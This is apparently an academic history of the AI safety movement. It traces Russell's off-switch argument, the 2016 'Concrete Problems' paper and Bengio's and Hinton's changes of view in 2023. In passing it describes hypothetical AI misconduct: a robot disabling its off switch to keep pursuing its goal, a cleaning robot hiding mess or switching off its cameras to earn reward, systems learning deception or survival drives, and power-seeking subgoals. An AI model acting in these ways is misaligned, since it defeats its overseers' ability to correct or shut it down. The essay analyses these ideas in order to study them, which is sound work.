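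Russell's criticism was public, but few of the people he was criticising can have heard it. He reached a much larger audience on 19 April 2014, when the *Huffington Post* published a comment on the film *Transcendence* that he had written with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A radio station had asked him about the film, in which activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. After the comment appeared, Russell writes, he was publicly committed to the view that "my own field of research posed a potential risk to my own species".

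Russell already had a tie to the movement by then, or acquired one within weeks. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which studies dangers that could end human civilisation, named him as a new adviser on the safe development of advanced AI in an undated announcement, *Advisory board additions*. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice dated 6 May lists him, Hawking and Tegmark as members of the centre's advisory board, so three of the article's four authors were on the board.

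This makes it hard to treat the article as a complaint that came before any contact with the movement. The Dulwich talk is easier to treat that way, because there is no dated evidence that Russell had joined the board by November 2013. But he had discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's papers in the 2009 edition of his textbook, so their arguments could have influenced him even if nobody had recruited him in person.

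The idea Russell is best known for came to him in Paris, where he held a visiting chair from 2012 to 2014. He had joined a choir and was learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* by listening to it on the metro. The music made him think that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience, and he then wondered how a machine could know what that was. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) dates this to 2014, and *AI and Uncertainty*, based partly on an interview with him, puts it on a winter evening that year. He was already convinced that there was a problem and had spoken about it at Dulwich, so this idea was the start of a remedy.

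### The open letter of January 2015

In December 2014 Russell asked AI researchers to change their field's goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that was provably aligned with human values. He compared this with nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containing the reaction as part of the job. He thought it would be misguided for governments to regulate basic research, given AI's potential benefits.

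The open letter he drafted the next month was milder. It recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Russell was the first to sign, and thousands followed, including leading AI researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Elon Musk, who also signed, contributed money for research, and about 300 research groups had applied for a share of it by the end of March. The Future of Life Institute, which ran the competition, funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI.

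The signatures alone are weak evidence of how many researchers shared Russell's worry. Hardly anyone wants AI systems to do what people do not want, so sceptics could sign without conceding much. In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both think a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and nobody should panic, and that they differ only in which point they stress.

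The applications are better evidence, since writing a research proposal takes effort and ties a group's name to the subject. Some applicants may have cared more about the money than the cause, but a researcher could now get a grant to work on keeping AI beneficial, with the support of a letter signed by the leaders of the field. Almost none of this was possible in 2010, when Yudkowsky and his colleagues drew up their list of research projects.

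The letter also addressed the people who did the research and gave them something to apply for, which Wiener, Good and Joy had not managed. With the letter, he moved from criticising his field to organising an effort to change it.

### What Russell complained about

Russell's complaint is that AI researchers build machines to pursue fixed objectives, which people will state wrongly. In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he sums up the field's assumption as "The more intelligent, the better". In *Human Compatible*, he uses the term "standard model" for the usual approach of building a machine that optimises, giving it an objective and letting it go.

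This approach worked while machines were stupid and mostly stayed in laboratories. If someone gave a machine a bad objective, they could usually switch it off, correct the mistake and try again. A more capable machine would pursue the same bad objective more effectively and, for the reasons Omohundro had given, resist being switched off. Researchers' own success would therefore make the problem worse, so this was a direct complaint against the field's central tendency.

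In an interview with Woodson (2020), Russell gave an example from ordinary machine learning. Engineers usually train image-recognition programs to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google learned that some mistakes are worse than others when its software labelled a human being as a gorilla. Russell estimated that people use about 20,000 categories for the things they see. That allows for about 400 million kinds of mistake (20,000 × 20,000), and nobody has ever written down how bad each one would be.

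The example shows that competent engineers can state an objective wrongly without noticing. Russell's other favourite example is weaker. He argues that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to make users' views more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. Making users more predictable would help an algorithm maximise clicks, but the growth of political extremism has many possible causes.

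The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replies that the machine might understand this and still have no reason to care, if avoiding those problems is not part of its objective. Bostrom makes this point about the paperclip maker, and Russell defends it in the same chapter.

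### A machine with a reason to ask

Russell proposes that designers build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machines should start out unsure what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

Russell could draw on his own earlier research for the learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards and works out which behaviour will earn the most. In the late 1990s, while thinking about how insects walk, Russell realised that he wanted to do the reverse and work out from observed behaviour what reward it served. He called this inverse reinforcement learning, and later found that economists had studied a similar problem in the 1970s. A household robot using the method might watch its owner make coffee every morning and then look happy. It should infer that the owner wants coffee, without adopting the goal of having coffee itself.

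A few months after the idea he had on the metro, Russell went to Germany's foreign ministry for a meeting about how to govern AI, and discussed inverse reinforcement learning with Bostrom there. He told Quanta Magazine that this was where he connected the two ideas. A machine that did not know what people wanted could use inverse reinforcement learning to find out.

The uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose that a robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner. There is a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −20. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or explain its plan and let the owner stop it. If the owner permits the plan only when it is good, the expected values are:

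- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to the owner: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the owner knows something that it does not. This holds for any numbers. If *u* is the unknown value of the action to the owner and E means the expected value, then

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who blocks every harmful action and permits every helpful one. The right side is the value of the robot's better alternative, acting or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

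This answers part of Omohundro's argument. His chess robot disables its off switch because it is certain that winning games is the right goal, so it can only lose by being switched off. Russell's robot treats being switched off as evidence that it was about to do something wrong.

Russell discusses two assumptions on which the result depends. The first is that the person makes good decisions. If the owner of the papers chooses wrongly one time in ten, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6, which is still the best choice. If the owner chooses at random, deferring is worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Not every robot should always defer. A self-driving car, for example, should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the motorway.

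The second assumption is that the robot has not ruled out the truth from the start. Suppose it is sure a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to its owner, when the real figure is 12. As it watches the owner, it will become increasingly certain that the answer is 25 and lose its reason to ask. It will then behave much like the machines with fixed objectives that Russell wanted to replace. His solution is to give every logically possible preference some probability, but designers may find this difficult because people's preferences can depend on almost anything, including the day of the week.

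Russell also acknowledges the problems that people often act against their own preferences and that these preferences change. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's group had greatly clarified the problem and helped specify what behaviour people should be aiming for. The group's work gave researchers definitions to use and theorems to prove or improve, though this is a more modest achievement than a method for building safe machines.

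Russell still makes the same complaint but now asks for more. The summary of his January 2026 talk in Munich on the DLD conference's page *Stuart Russell* still describes the basic danger as the pursuit of superior machine intelligence without knowing how to control it. *The Professor's Paradox* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for strict controls on the development of superintelligent AI. In 2014 he had wanted researchers to change their field's goal themselves and had dismissed fears that people like him would call for regulating basic research. The two positions are consistent, because superintelligence is a narrower target than basic research, but he now relies much less on persuading his colleagues.

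### What he took from the outsiders

Russell credited the early advocates. In December 2014 he wrote that critics had refuted many weak arguments about AI risk, but that the more substantial ones, from Omohundro, Bostrom and others, remained largely unchallenged. A few months later he told Quanta Magazine that the most convincing argument was about a machine that is extremely good at optimising a slightly wrong goal, and he used an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

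In the notes to *Human Compatible*, Russell credits Omohundro with the argument about drives and Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion, and cites a 2013 report by Yudkowsky on whether each round of self-improvement would bring smaller gains than the last. He also writes that his first principle broadly resembles a 2004 proposal by Yudkowsky in which a superintelligent system would work out what humanity collectively wants. Several of the technical papers he cites on machines that reason about themselves came from MIRI.

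When Russell explains why a powerful machine with the wrong objective would be dangerous, he mostly uses arguments that outsiders had published between 2003 and 2014. But before MIRI existed, he had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded, and inverse reinforcement learning was his own idea. He also diagnosed what AI researchers were doing wrong and proposed a remedy in their own mathematical language.

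Russell's standing also made people listen who might have ignored the outsiders, even though his arguments were broadly similar to theirs. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, wrote in a comment printed at the front of *Human Compatible* that the book had made him "a convert" to Russell's concerns. He added, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." Publishers print such comments to sell books, but Pearl had no obvious need to mention the outsiders.

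### Resistance inside the field

Many AI researchers disagreed with Russell. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, who had worked with him on inverse reinforcement learning and had sat on the 2009 panel, compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another panel member, argued that the public should trust the experts, and later argued that most of them did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. At a debate in 2015, Robert Atkinson, the head of a technology policy foundation, suggested that talking about the risks would probably reduce funding for AI.

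Russell risked less than a junior researcher would have. He was in his early fifties, had tenure and had written the textbook many of his critics taught from. Frickel and Gross expect people in this position to act on their doubts. In 2020 he told Woodson that he had met a natural resistance to change but no coherent objection. His critics would have disagreed, but his career was secure enough that he could wait for them to change their minds.

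### The younger researchers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016. Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning laboratory. John Schulman was at OpenAI, a research organisation founded six months earlier. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the sixth author was one at Stanford.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its five problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that was the quickest way to cross the room. If its reward depended on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up or turn off its cameras. It could not ask its owner about every object on the floor, so it would have to learn what to throw away from a small amount of advice. It should experiment with new ways of mopping, but without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. What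 it had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

None of these examples requires superintelligence, and researchers could test most of them on small simulated systems. The paper's six authors set aside extreme scenarios, for which they cited Bostrom, and argued that people could discuss accidents productively without them. They described MIRI's work as more philosophical and so far not much concerned with modern machine learning. Frickel and Gross would call this framing, because the paper presented the movement's concern as a set of engineering problems that machine-learning researchers already had reason to care about.

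The six were less separate from the earlier advocates than this suggests. Christiano had written a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and others in 2013 and received support from the grant programme attached to Russell's letter. The outsiders had also already raised the worry about a system that earns its reward in an unintended way. Yudkowsky gave the example of a machine that makes tiny smiley faces, and Omohundro gave the example of a robot that changes its own score.

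None of the six was eminent in 2016, and Olah did not have a university degree. But they had jobs or doctoral places at some of the most sought-after institutions in AI, so they fit what Frickel and Gross say about well-connected younger scholars. Frickel and Gross's explanation, that good connections partly protect such scholars when they dissent, fits less well. Google announced the paper on its own research blog, so its employees were hardly defying the company by writing it.

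AI companies also formed their first safety teams around this time. Amodei moved to OpenAI later in 2016 and led its safety research. DeepMind, which Shane Legg had co-founded and Google had bought in 2014, set up a safety group. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016, on how to stop a learning system from learning to avoid interruption. That year Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, largely with money from the Open Philanthropy Project.

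By the end of 2016, a young researcher could therefore study AI safety at a leading university or company. The companies that paid for much of this work were also trying to build more capable AI as quickly as they could, so having safety teams did not mean they had accepted the whole complaint.

### Did the movement begin only here?

A defender of Frickel and Gross's proposition could argue that AI safety became a movement only in 2014–16. Their definition of a movement requires resistance from others in the field, and the early advocates had met little resistance aimed at them. By 2015, prominent AI researchers were disagreeing with one another in public.

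The movement was also more clearly political, in Frickel and Gross's sense, than before. There were grants to compete for and posts to fill, and some people feared that AI would lose funding if the public took the risks seriously. The movement also had a programme that ordinary machine-learning researchers could follow. On this view, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were forerunners, much as Wiener and Good had been, and the movement began when a secure senior insider complained and well-connected juniors turned the complaint into research. That is close to what Frickel and Gross would expect.

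The main difficulty is that the earlier advocates had already built so much. By 2009 they had two institutes, an annual conference and public forums, and by 2010 they had published a list of research projects. The eminent figures who wrote about the dangers in 2014 acknowledged this. They complained in an April article, in a passage quoted in Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously*, that there was little serious research on the dangers "outside small non-profit institutes", and they named four of them. Hawking, Russell and colleagues named the same four in *The Independent* in May. The four included MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which had each existed for more than eight years, whereas Wiener and Good had built nothing comparable.

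Choosing the later date also gets cause and effect partly backwards. Russell had read the early advocates before he complained, used their arguments when he did, and worked out his remedy in a conversation with one of them. He might have reached the same view without them, because he had been asking the right question since the 1980s. But he had asked it in his textbook in 1995, the year he shared a major prize, and no movement followed. The comparison is imperfect, because AI was progressing much more slowly then and he was not yet complaining. Still, it suggests that an eminent researcher's interest was not enough to start a movement without faster progress, an organised community, or both.

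A more modest defence is that insiders started the subfield of technical AI safety within machine learning, whoever started the wider movement. This is largely true, but Frickel and Gross say that successful movements often end by becoming something more settled, such as a subfield or a discipline. What Russell and the younger researchers did in 2014–16 fits that later stage better than it fits a beginning. They brought the movement members, money and prestige, which is better evidence for Frickel and Gross's three propositions about success than for the one about emergence.

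## Why did Bengio and Hinton change their minds in 2023?

Bengio and Hinton changed their minds mainly because language models improved much faster than they had expected. During 2023 both came to think that AI might surpass people within 5 to 20 years. Hinton had already talked about the danger with Bostrom in 2015, and Bengio had heard Russell speak about it by early 2017, but both had carried on making AI more capable.

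Few AI researchers had higher standing than Bengio and Hinton. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, which had become the field's main method. Hinton was an emeritus professor at Toronto and had worked at Google for about ten years. Bengio led a deep-learning institute in Montreal, now called Mila. In 2003 he had shown that neural networks could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, which TIME describes as a foundation of modern language models. Russell had wondered since the 1980s whether success in AI might be a problem, but Bengio and Hinton had discounted the danger for most of their careers, so "conversion" describes them better than it describes him.

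### What Bengio knew before 2023

Bengio's contact with AI safety went back about eight years. In 2015, he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell drafted. Hinton, LeCun, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed it. But the signatories included sceptics, and Bengio was still a sceptic when he signed.

In January 2016, Knight asked Bengio whether an AI could start improving itself and become difficult to control (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight 2016). Bengio answered that nobody built AI that way. He said machine learning was slow and painstaking, needed millions of examples, and improved machines only in very specialised ways. He used to think, he said, that the field should call itself "artificial stupidity". He agreed that people should discuss AI's eventual consequences, but he was more worried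 about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.

V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, wrote on LessWrong that Bengio had joined the public sceptics. David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, was more hopeful, commenting that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". A commenter on a 2017 forum post, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, confirmed that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at the institute and had helped significantly to get Bengio interested. Another recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive" three years earlier. These are only forum comments, but they suggest that a student was bringing the movement's concerns to his eminent supervisor, the reverse of a high-status complainant gathering junior followers.

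In January 2017 Bengio attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, where Horvitz's panel had met eight years before. Afterwards he told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that Russell's proposals were "pretty inspiring" and that the discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him. He confirmed that he had not thought about AI safety as much before, and said it was "not a community I really knew". He signed the conference's principles. One called for assurance that highly autonomous systems would share human values, but he thought "assured" was too strong because perfect alignment might be impossible.

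Six months later the movement was paying for some of Bengio's research. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), describes $2.4 million over four years for work on AI safety, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. The funder wanted more machine-learning experts to know about the risks, and it chose Bengio partly because many of the most talented young researchers passed through his lab. It was clearly recruiting a high-status actor and his students on purpose. Luke Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Frickel about intellectual movements in 2014, later handled another of the funder's grants to Mila, but there is no sign that he was applying Frickel's theory.

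Bengio learned from all this but did not change his research. He also read a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which argues that machines pursuing badly stated objectives could escape human control. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he understood the argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant for him and his career. He still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would enjoy many benefits long before then. He was glad that some people studied safety, and he kept trying to give deep learning the ability to reason.

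Bengio also waited because he thought human-level AI was so far off that it would probably work quite differently from current systems, and that nobody could design safety measures for a machine they could not describe. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have written rules for aeroplane safety before the Wright brothers. Bengio replies that he used to think exactly like this.

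### What ChatGPT changed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it produced incoherent text, which suggested that it was still poor at "system 2" thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed, as he had not expected AI systems to master language so soon. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning too.

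He was also struck by how little GPT-4's design seemed to have changed from earlier models. As far as he could tell, its makers had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked some ingredients for reasoning, but GPT-4 was doing much of what he had thought required them. He had also spent over two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. If scale alone had brought AI this far, and his research or someone else's could supply the rest, human-level AI might be close. He cut his estimate of when it would arrive from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

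These figures are rough. In the *FAQ*, Bengio gives his old range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% confidence interval. The direction and approximate size of the change are the same in both accounts, and only those matter here.

In March, Bengio signed a public letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. By his account, he read more about AI safety only after he had become worried. He then concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable", and that he had been contributing to the race to build one.

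Bengio had help from people in the movement. In his essay, he thanks Krueger and Sören Mindermann, another AI safety researcher. The people he thanks for comments on the *FAQ* include Russell, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. People who comment on a draft have not necessarily persuaded its author, but Bengio could clearly find experts in the movement within weeks of looking for them.

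Bengio did not claim that disaster was certain. He compared the debate with one between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it cautious to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume the reaction would happen and prepare for it. Bengio agreed with Fermi that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but thought that people deciding what to do should act more like Szilard.

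### Hinton's conversation with Bostrom in 2015

The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in London, where Hinton gave the keynote and Bostrom also spoke. Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

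Hinton may have been echoing Bostrom when he used the word "hopeless." Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained that some people thought controlling AI was hopeless and others thought it would be easy, so neither group saw any need to make an effort. But Hinton's explanation was about governments misusing AI, and he discussed control only when the reporter asked about it. He then said that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that a baby can control its mother only because of biological hardwiring.

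In 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, but he had no complaint. He did not ask AI researchers to change direction, and he gave a frank reason for continuing his own work. Like Good in 1965 and McAllester in 2009, he held the belief without the complaint, though they looked forward to the result and he expected it to be bad. Even if we stretch Frickel and Gross's word "harbor" to cover him, 2015 is too late to help explain how the movement emerged, since he was talking to one of its founders at the time.

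In May 2023 Hinton told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", but the earlier conversation shows that he had thought about it and set it aside. When he gave Lazarus an example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, he again used a baby and its mother.

### What convinced Hinton

Hinton's change of mind began with a failure in his research. In 1986 he had helped popularize backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. It works backward from an error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. Hinton doubted that the brain learned this way, and in his last years at Google he looked for methods that biological hardware could use. These methods worked in small networks but fell further behind backpropagation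 as the networks grew.

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like brains. Early in 2023 he began to suspect that digital systems learned better than brains, and that his methods were not at fault. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years working on the subject, he had thought brains were better.

The brain-like methods Hinton tried were worse than backpropagation at large scale. This is only weak evidence that the brain's own method is worse too, because nobody knows exactly what that method is.

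His point about copying is stronger. Engineers can run many identical copies of a digital network, give each copy different data, and combine what they learn after every step:

w(new) = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here *w* is the strengths of all the connections, which every copy shares. Each *g* is the gradient one copy calculates from its own data, and it shows how changing each connection would affect the error. The number of copies is *n*, and η is a small number that keeps each step short. Every copy then uses the new strengths, so each benefits from data that only the others have processed. With 1,000 copies, a system can process in a day what a single copy would need almost three years to process.

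People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections, so they have to teach one another with words. Bengio, who took up Hinton's argument, puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second. Suppose a network has a trillion connections and a computer stores each as a 16-bit number. Reading them all out at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years, while a fast data link could copy them in a few minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to people, since a teacher can explain an idea without describing every connection in her brain, but it shows why a digital system could know far more than any one person. Hinton's example for Lazarus was a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with a disease that most doctors never see.

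Language models seemed to confirm these ideas. Hinton said he was shocked that Google's PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. He also gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with blue, white and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones alone. According to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*, Hinton estimated that large language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in the brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that it might therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain. However, GPT-4 had also read far more than any person could, which may explain much of the difference.

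Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. By May 2023 he thought it might take 20 years, or only five. He changed his mind partly because he had spent years trying and failing to improve on backpropagation. Few outsiders could have had that experience, and Yudkowsky, who had been warning of the danger for about 20 years, had not.

### The argument and the urgency

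| | Stuart Russell | Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier exposure | Asked what would happen if AI succeeded in his 1995 textbook; discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro in the 2009 edition | Signed the 2015 letter; heard Russell speak in 2017; received a safety grant that year; read *Human Compatible* before it came out | Signed the 2015 letter; talked with Bostrom the same year |
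| Trigger | Rapid progress in deep learning from about 2011 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | PaLM and GPT-4; his failure to match backpropagation |
| Source of the argument | Omohundro and Bostrom, with his own account of badly stated objectives | Mainly Russell, then wider reading on AI safety and Hinton's point about copying | His own comparison of brains and computers; an argument about control close to Omohundro's |
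| Action taken | Drafted the 2015 letter; founded a research centre | Signed public letters; testified to the US Senate; moved his research to safety; founded LawZero | Left Google to speak freely; warned the public in talks and interviews |

Bengio and Hinton changed their minds when they did because of progress in AI, but much of the argument was older. Bengio got it from the outsiders mainly through Russell.

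It is harder to establish whether earlier writers on AI safety influenced Hinton. At a conference in May 2023, he said that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon find that gaining control helps with nearly every other goal, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Omohundro had made almost the same argument in 2007, and Bostrom had repeated it in *Superintelligence*. Hinton may have got it from them or worked it out for himself. He also argued from evolution that if several advanced systems compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will replace the others, and being kind to people may not help it do so.

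Bengio offers a simple calculation that can separate the argument from the urgency. He asks experts to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society does not introduce new regulation:

- *A*: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a medium-sized company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
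- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The outsiders' argument mostly concerns *C* and *D*, but ChatGPT mostly affected *A*. Suppose (with invented numbers) that someone puts *B* at 50%, *C* at 40% and *D* at 80%. The chance of at least one of *B* and *C* is then 70%, and the chance that defences fail is 20%, so the risk is 14% of P(A). If P(A) rises from 2% to 50%, the risk rises from about 0.3% to 7%, a 25-fold increase, even though this person's view of the argument has not changed.

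A reader of *Human Compatible* could therefore accept everything in it and still see little danger in the next ten years, which was roughly Bengio's position in 2019. But a low P(A) only postpones the danger, and Yudkowsky had wanted the research to start well in advance. Bengio's aeroplane objection was his answer to the case for starting early, and ChatGPT weakened that objection by showing what a dangerous future system might look like.

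Progress alone did not convince everyone. LeCun shared Bengio and Hinton's prize, had similar expertise and saw the same language models, but he expected them to bring "a new renaissance for humanity". According to AI Business, he completely disagreed that machines would dominate people just because they were smarter, saying that the smartest people are rarely the most dominant. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings a wish to dominate, but it does not answer Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot seeks power only because power helps it win games.

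The three prizewinners' cases suggest that researchers developed a complaint only when they both accepted the argument and thought the danger was near. Hinton in 2015 and Bengio in 2019 knew the argument but thought the danger was remote. LeCun in 2023 saw the progress but rejected the argument. Three people are too few to prove the pattern, and LeCun may also have thought that human-level AI was further away than the other two did. But the pattern fits the wider history, since Wiener, Good and Yudkowsky had published versions of the argument without changing the field, and by 2023 thousands of researchers had watched AI improve without objecting to it.

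### How far to trust their accounts

People who change their minds may misremember why, recalling their old views as more foolish, or their new ones as more logical, than they were. But there are records of both men's earlier views from before the change. Hinton's guess of 2070 or later supports his statement that he had thought smarter-than-human AI was many decades away. Bengio's 2016 interview with Knight supports his memory of thinking AI systems were too weak to be a threat.

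The records also show that the movement had more contact with Bengio before ChatGPT than his essay suggests. The essay mentions the preprint of Russell's book but not the 2017 conference or the safety grant. Bengio had not objected to the direction of AI research before members of the movement approached him, which counts against treating his complaint as independent of it. There is also no record of Hinton objecting before he met Bostrom.

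Bengio has also changed the emphasis of his explanation. In 2023 he mostly described new evidence about how soon human-level AI might arrive. Bengio (2026) wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. Both explanations may be true. He was reasonable to wait in 2019 if the new evidence mattered most, but if motivated reasoning did, he already had enough evidence to worry and after ChatGPT no longer had an excuse not to. Bengio probably cannot tell how much each contributed, and neither can anyone else.

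Hinton's reports of his feelings are not quite consistent either. According to AI Business, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus that he did not really have regrets, because the risks had looked distant and uncertain when he made his decisions. He also had several reasons for leaving Google. At 75 he was finding technical work harder, he wanted to praise the company's conduct without seeming biased, and he thought that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves a little. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of how strongly he felt about the danger, though after leaving he did warn people about it.

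Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That makes it less likely that one followed the other, but they were hardly independent, because they were old colleagues with similar training reacting to the same few language models. By the time Bengio wrote his essay, he was also using Hinton's argument about digital copies.

Bengio warned that confirmation bias and self-serving bias were probably still affecting his thinking. Before 2023, his reputation depended on deep learning being good for the world. He now runs an organisation that raises money to make AI safe, so he has a stake in people believing the danger is real and his remedy works. These interests don't show that his arguments are wrong, but they are a good reason not to rely much on his sincerity when judging them.

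### Critics of their own success

Frickel and Gross's typical dissenter thinks a field's dominant approach is mistaken and is secure enough to act on that view. Bengio and Hinton had the security, but they had done as much as anyone to create their field's dominant approach, and they objected that it was working too well. In Frickel and Gross's own example, Garfinkel led a rebellion against Parsons's sociology. The equivalent here would be Parsons leading that rebellion himself.

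Hinton had been a more typical dissenter when he was young. In the 1970s most AI researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules, and many thought that a large network could not learn much from data alone. His doctoral supervisor advised him to work on symbolic AI for the sake of his career, but he kept working on neural networks. He was junior then and had a lot to lose, whereas in 2023 he was 75, famous and about to retire.

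The second time, nobody could deny Bengio or Hinton a job or a place in a journal for warning about AI. For Bengio, the main harm seems to have been to his self-respect. He wrote that it was painful to think he might have contributed to something greatly destructive, and he told TIME it was like learning that he had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". Frickel and Gross's argument is about professional risk, so it does not cover this kind of harm. A field's eminent founders may be the people best protected from colleagues' anger but also those with the strongest motive not to see the problem, which could help explain why people of such high status complained so late.

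Bengio and Hinton's past work made their criticism more persuasive. Critics who had never built a neural network could be accused of misunderstanding the technology or envying the people who made it work. It was harder to accuse Bengio or Hinton of this, because they had helped build the technology and it had made them famous. Their credibility made them valuable recruits to the AI safety movement, but the movement was already at least 14 years old, and their value to it does not show that they helped start it.

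### What they have done since

Hinton has mainly been a public voice. In 2023 he told Brown's conference audience that he was sounding the alarm but had no simple solution. He told Lazarus that there was no chance of a pause in AI development, because China would not stop if the West did. He also defended Google, saying it had responsibly held back its chatbots until competition from Microsoft and OpenAI forced it to release them. He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, so his status was still rising after he became a critic.

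Bengio has done more organising. He chairs the International AI Safety Report (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation in Montreal. Its main project, Scientist AI, is based on his view that the ways companies train AI produce hidden goals. A system that learns to imitate people may pick up their wish to survive, and one that learns to win people's approval may find that deceiving them works.

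Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, explains that LawZero's proposed alternative is a system trained to estimate what is probably true, instead of what a person would say next. The training data would distinguish someone stating a claim from the claim being true. If many people say that the Earth is flat, the system should infer that they hold a false belief. The resulting predictor would have no goals of its own, much as a weather model has no preference for sunshine.

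Such a predictor could serve as a safety check on other AI systems. Before an AI agent acted, the predictor would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, the software would stop an agent from deleting a company's files if the predictor estimated a 1 in 500 chance of serious harm. Bengio also thinks LawZero can build a safe agent from the predictor by using it to predict which action would achieve a goal without breaking a safety rule.

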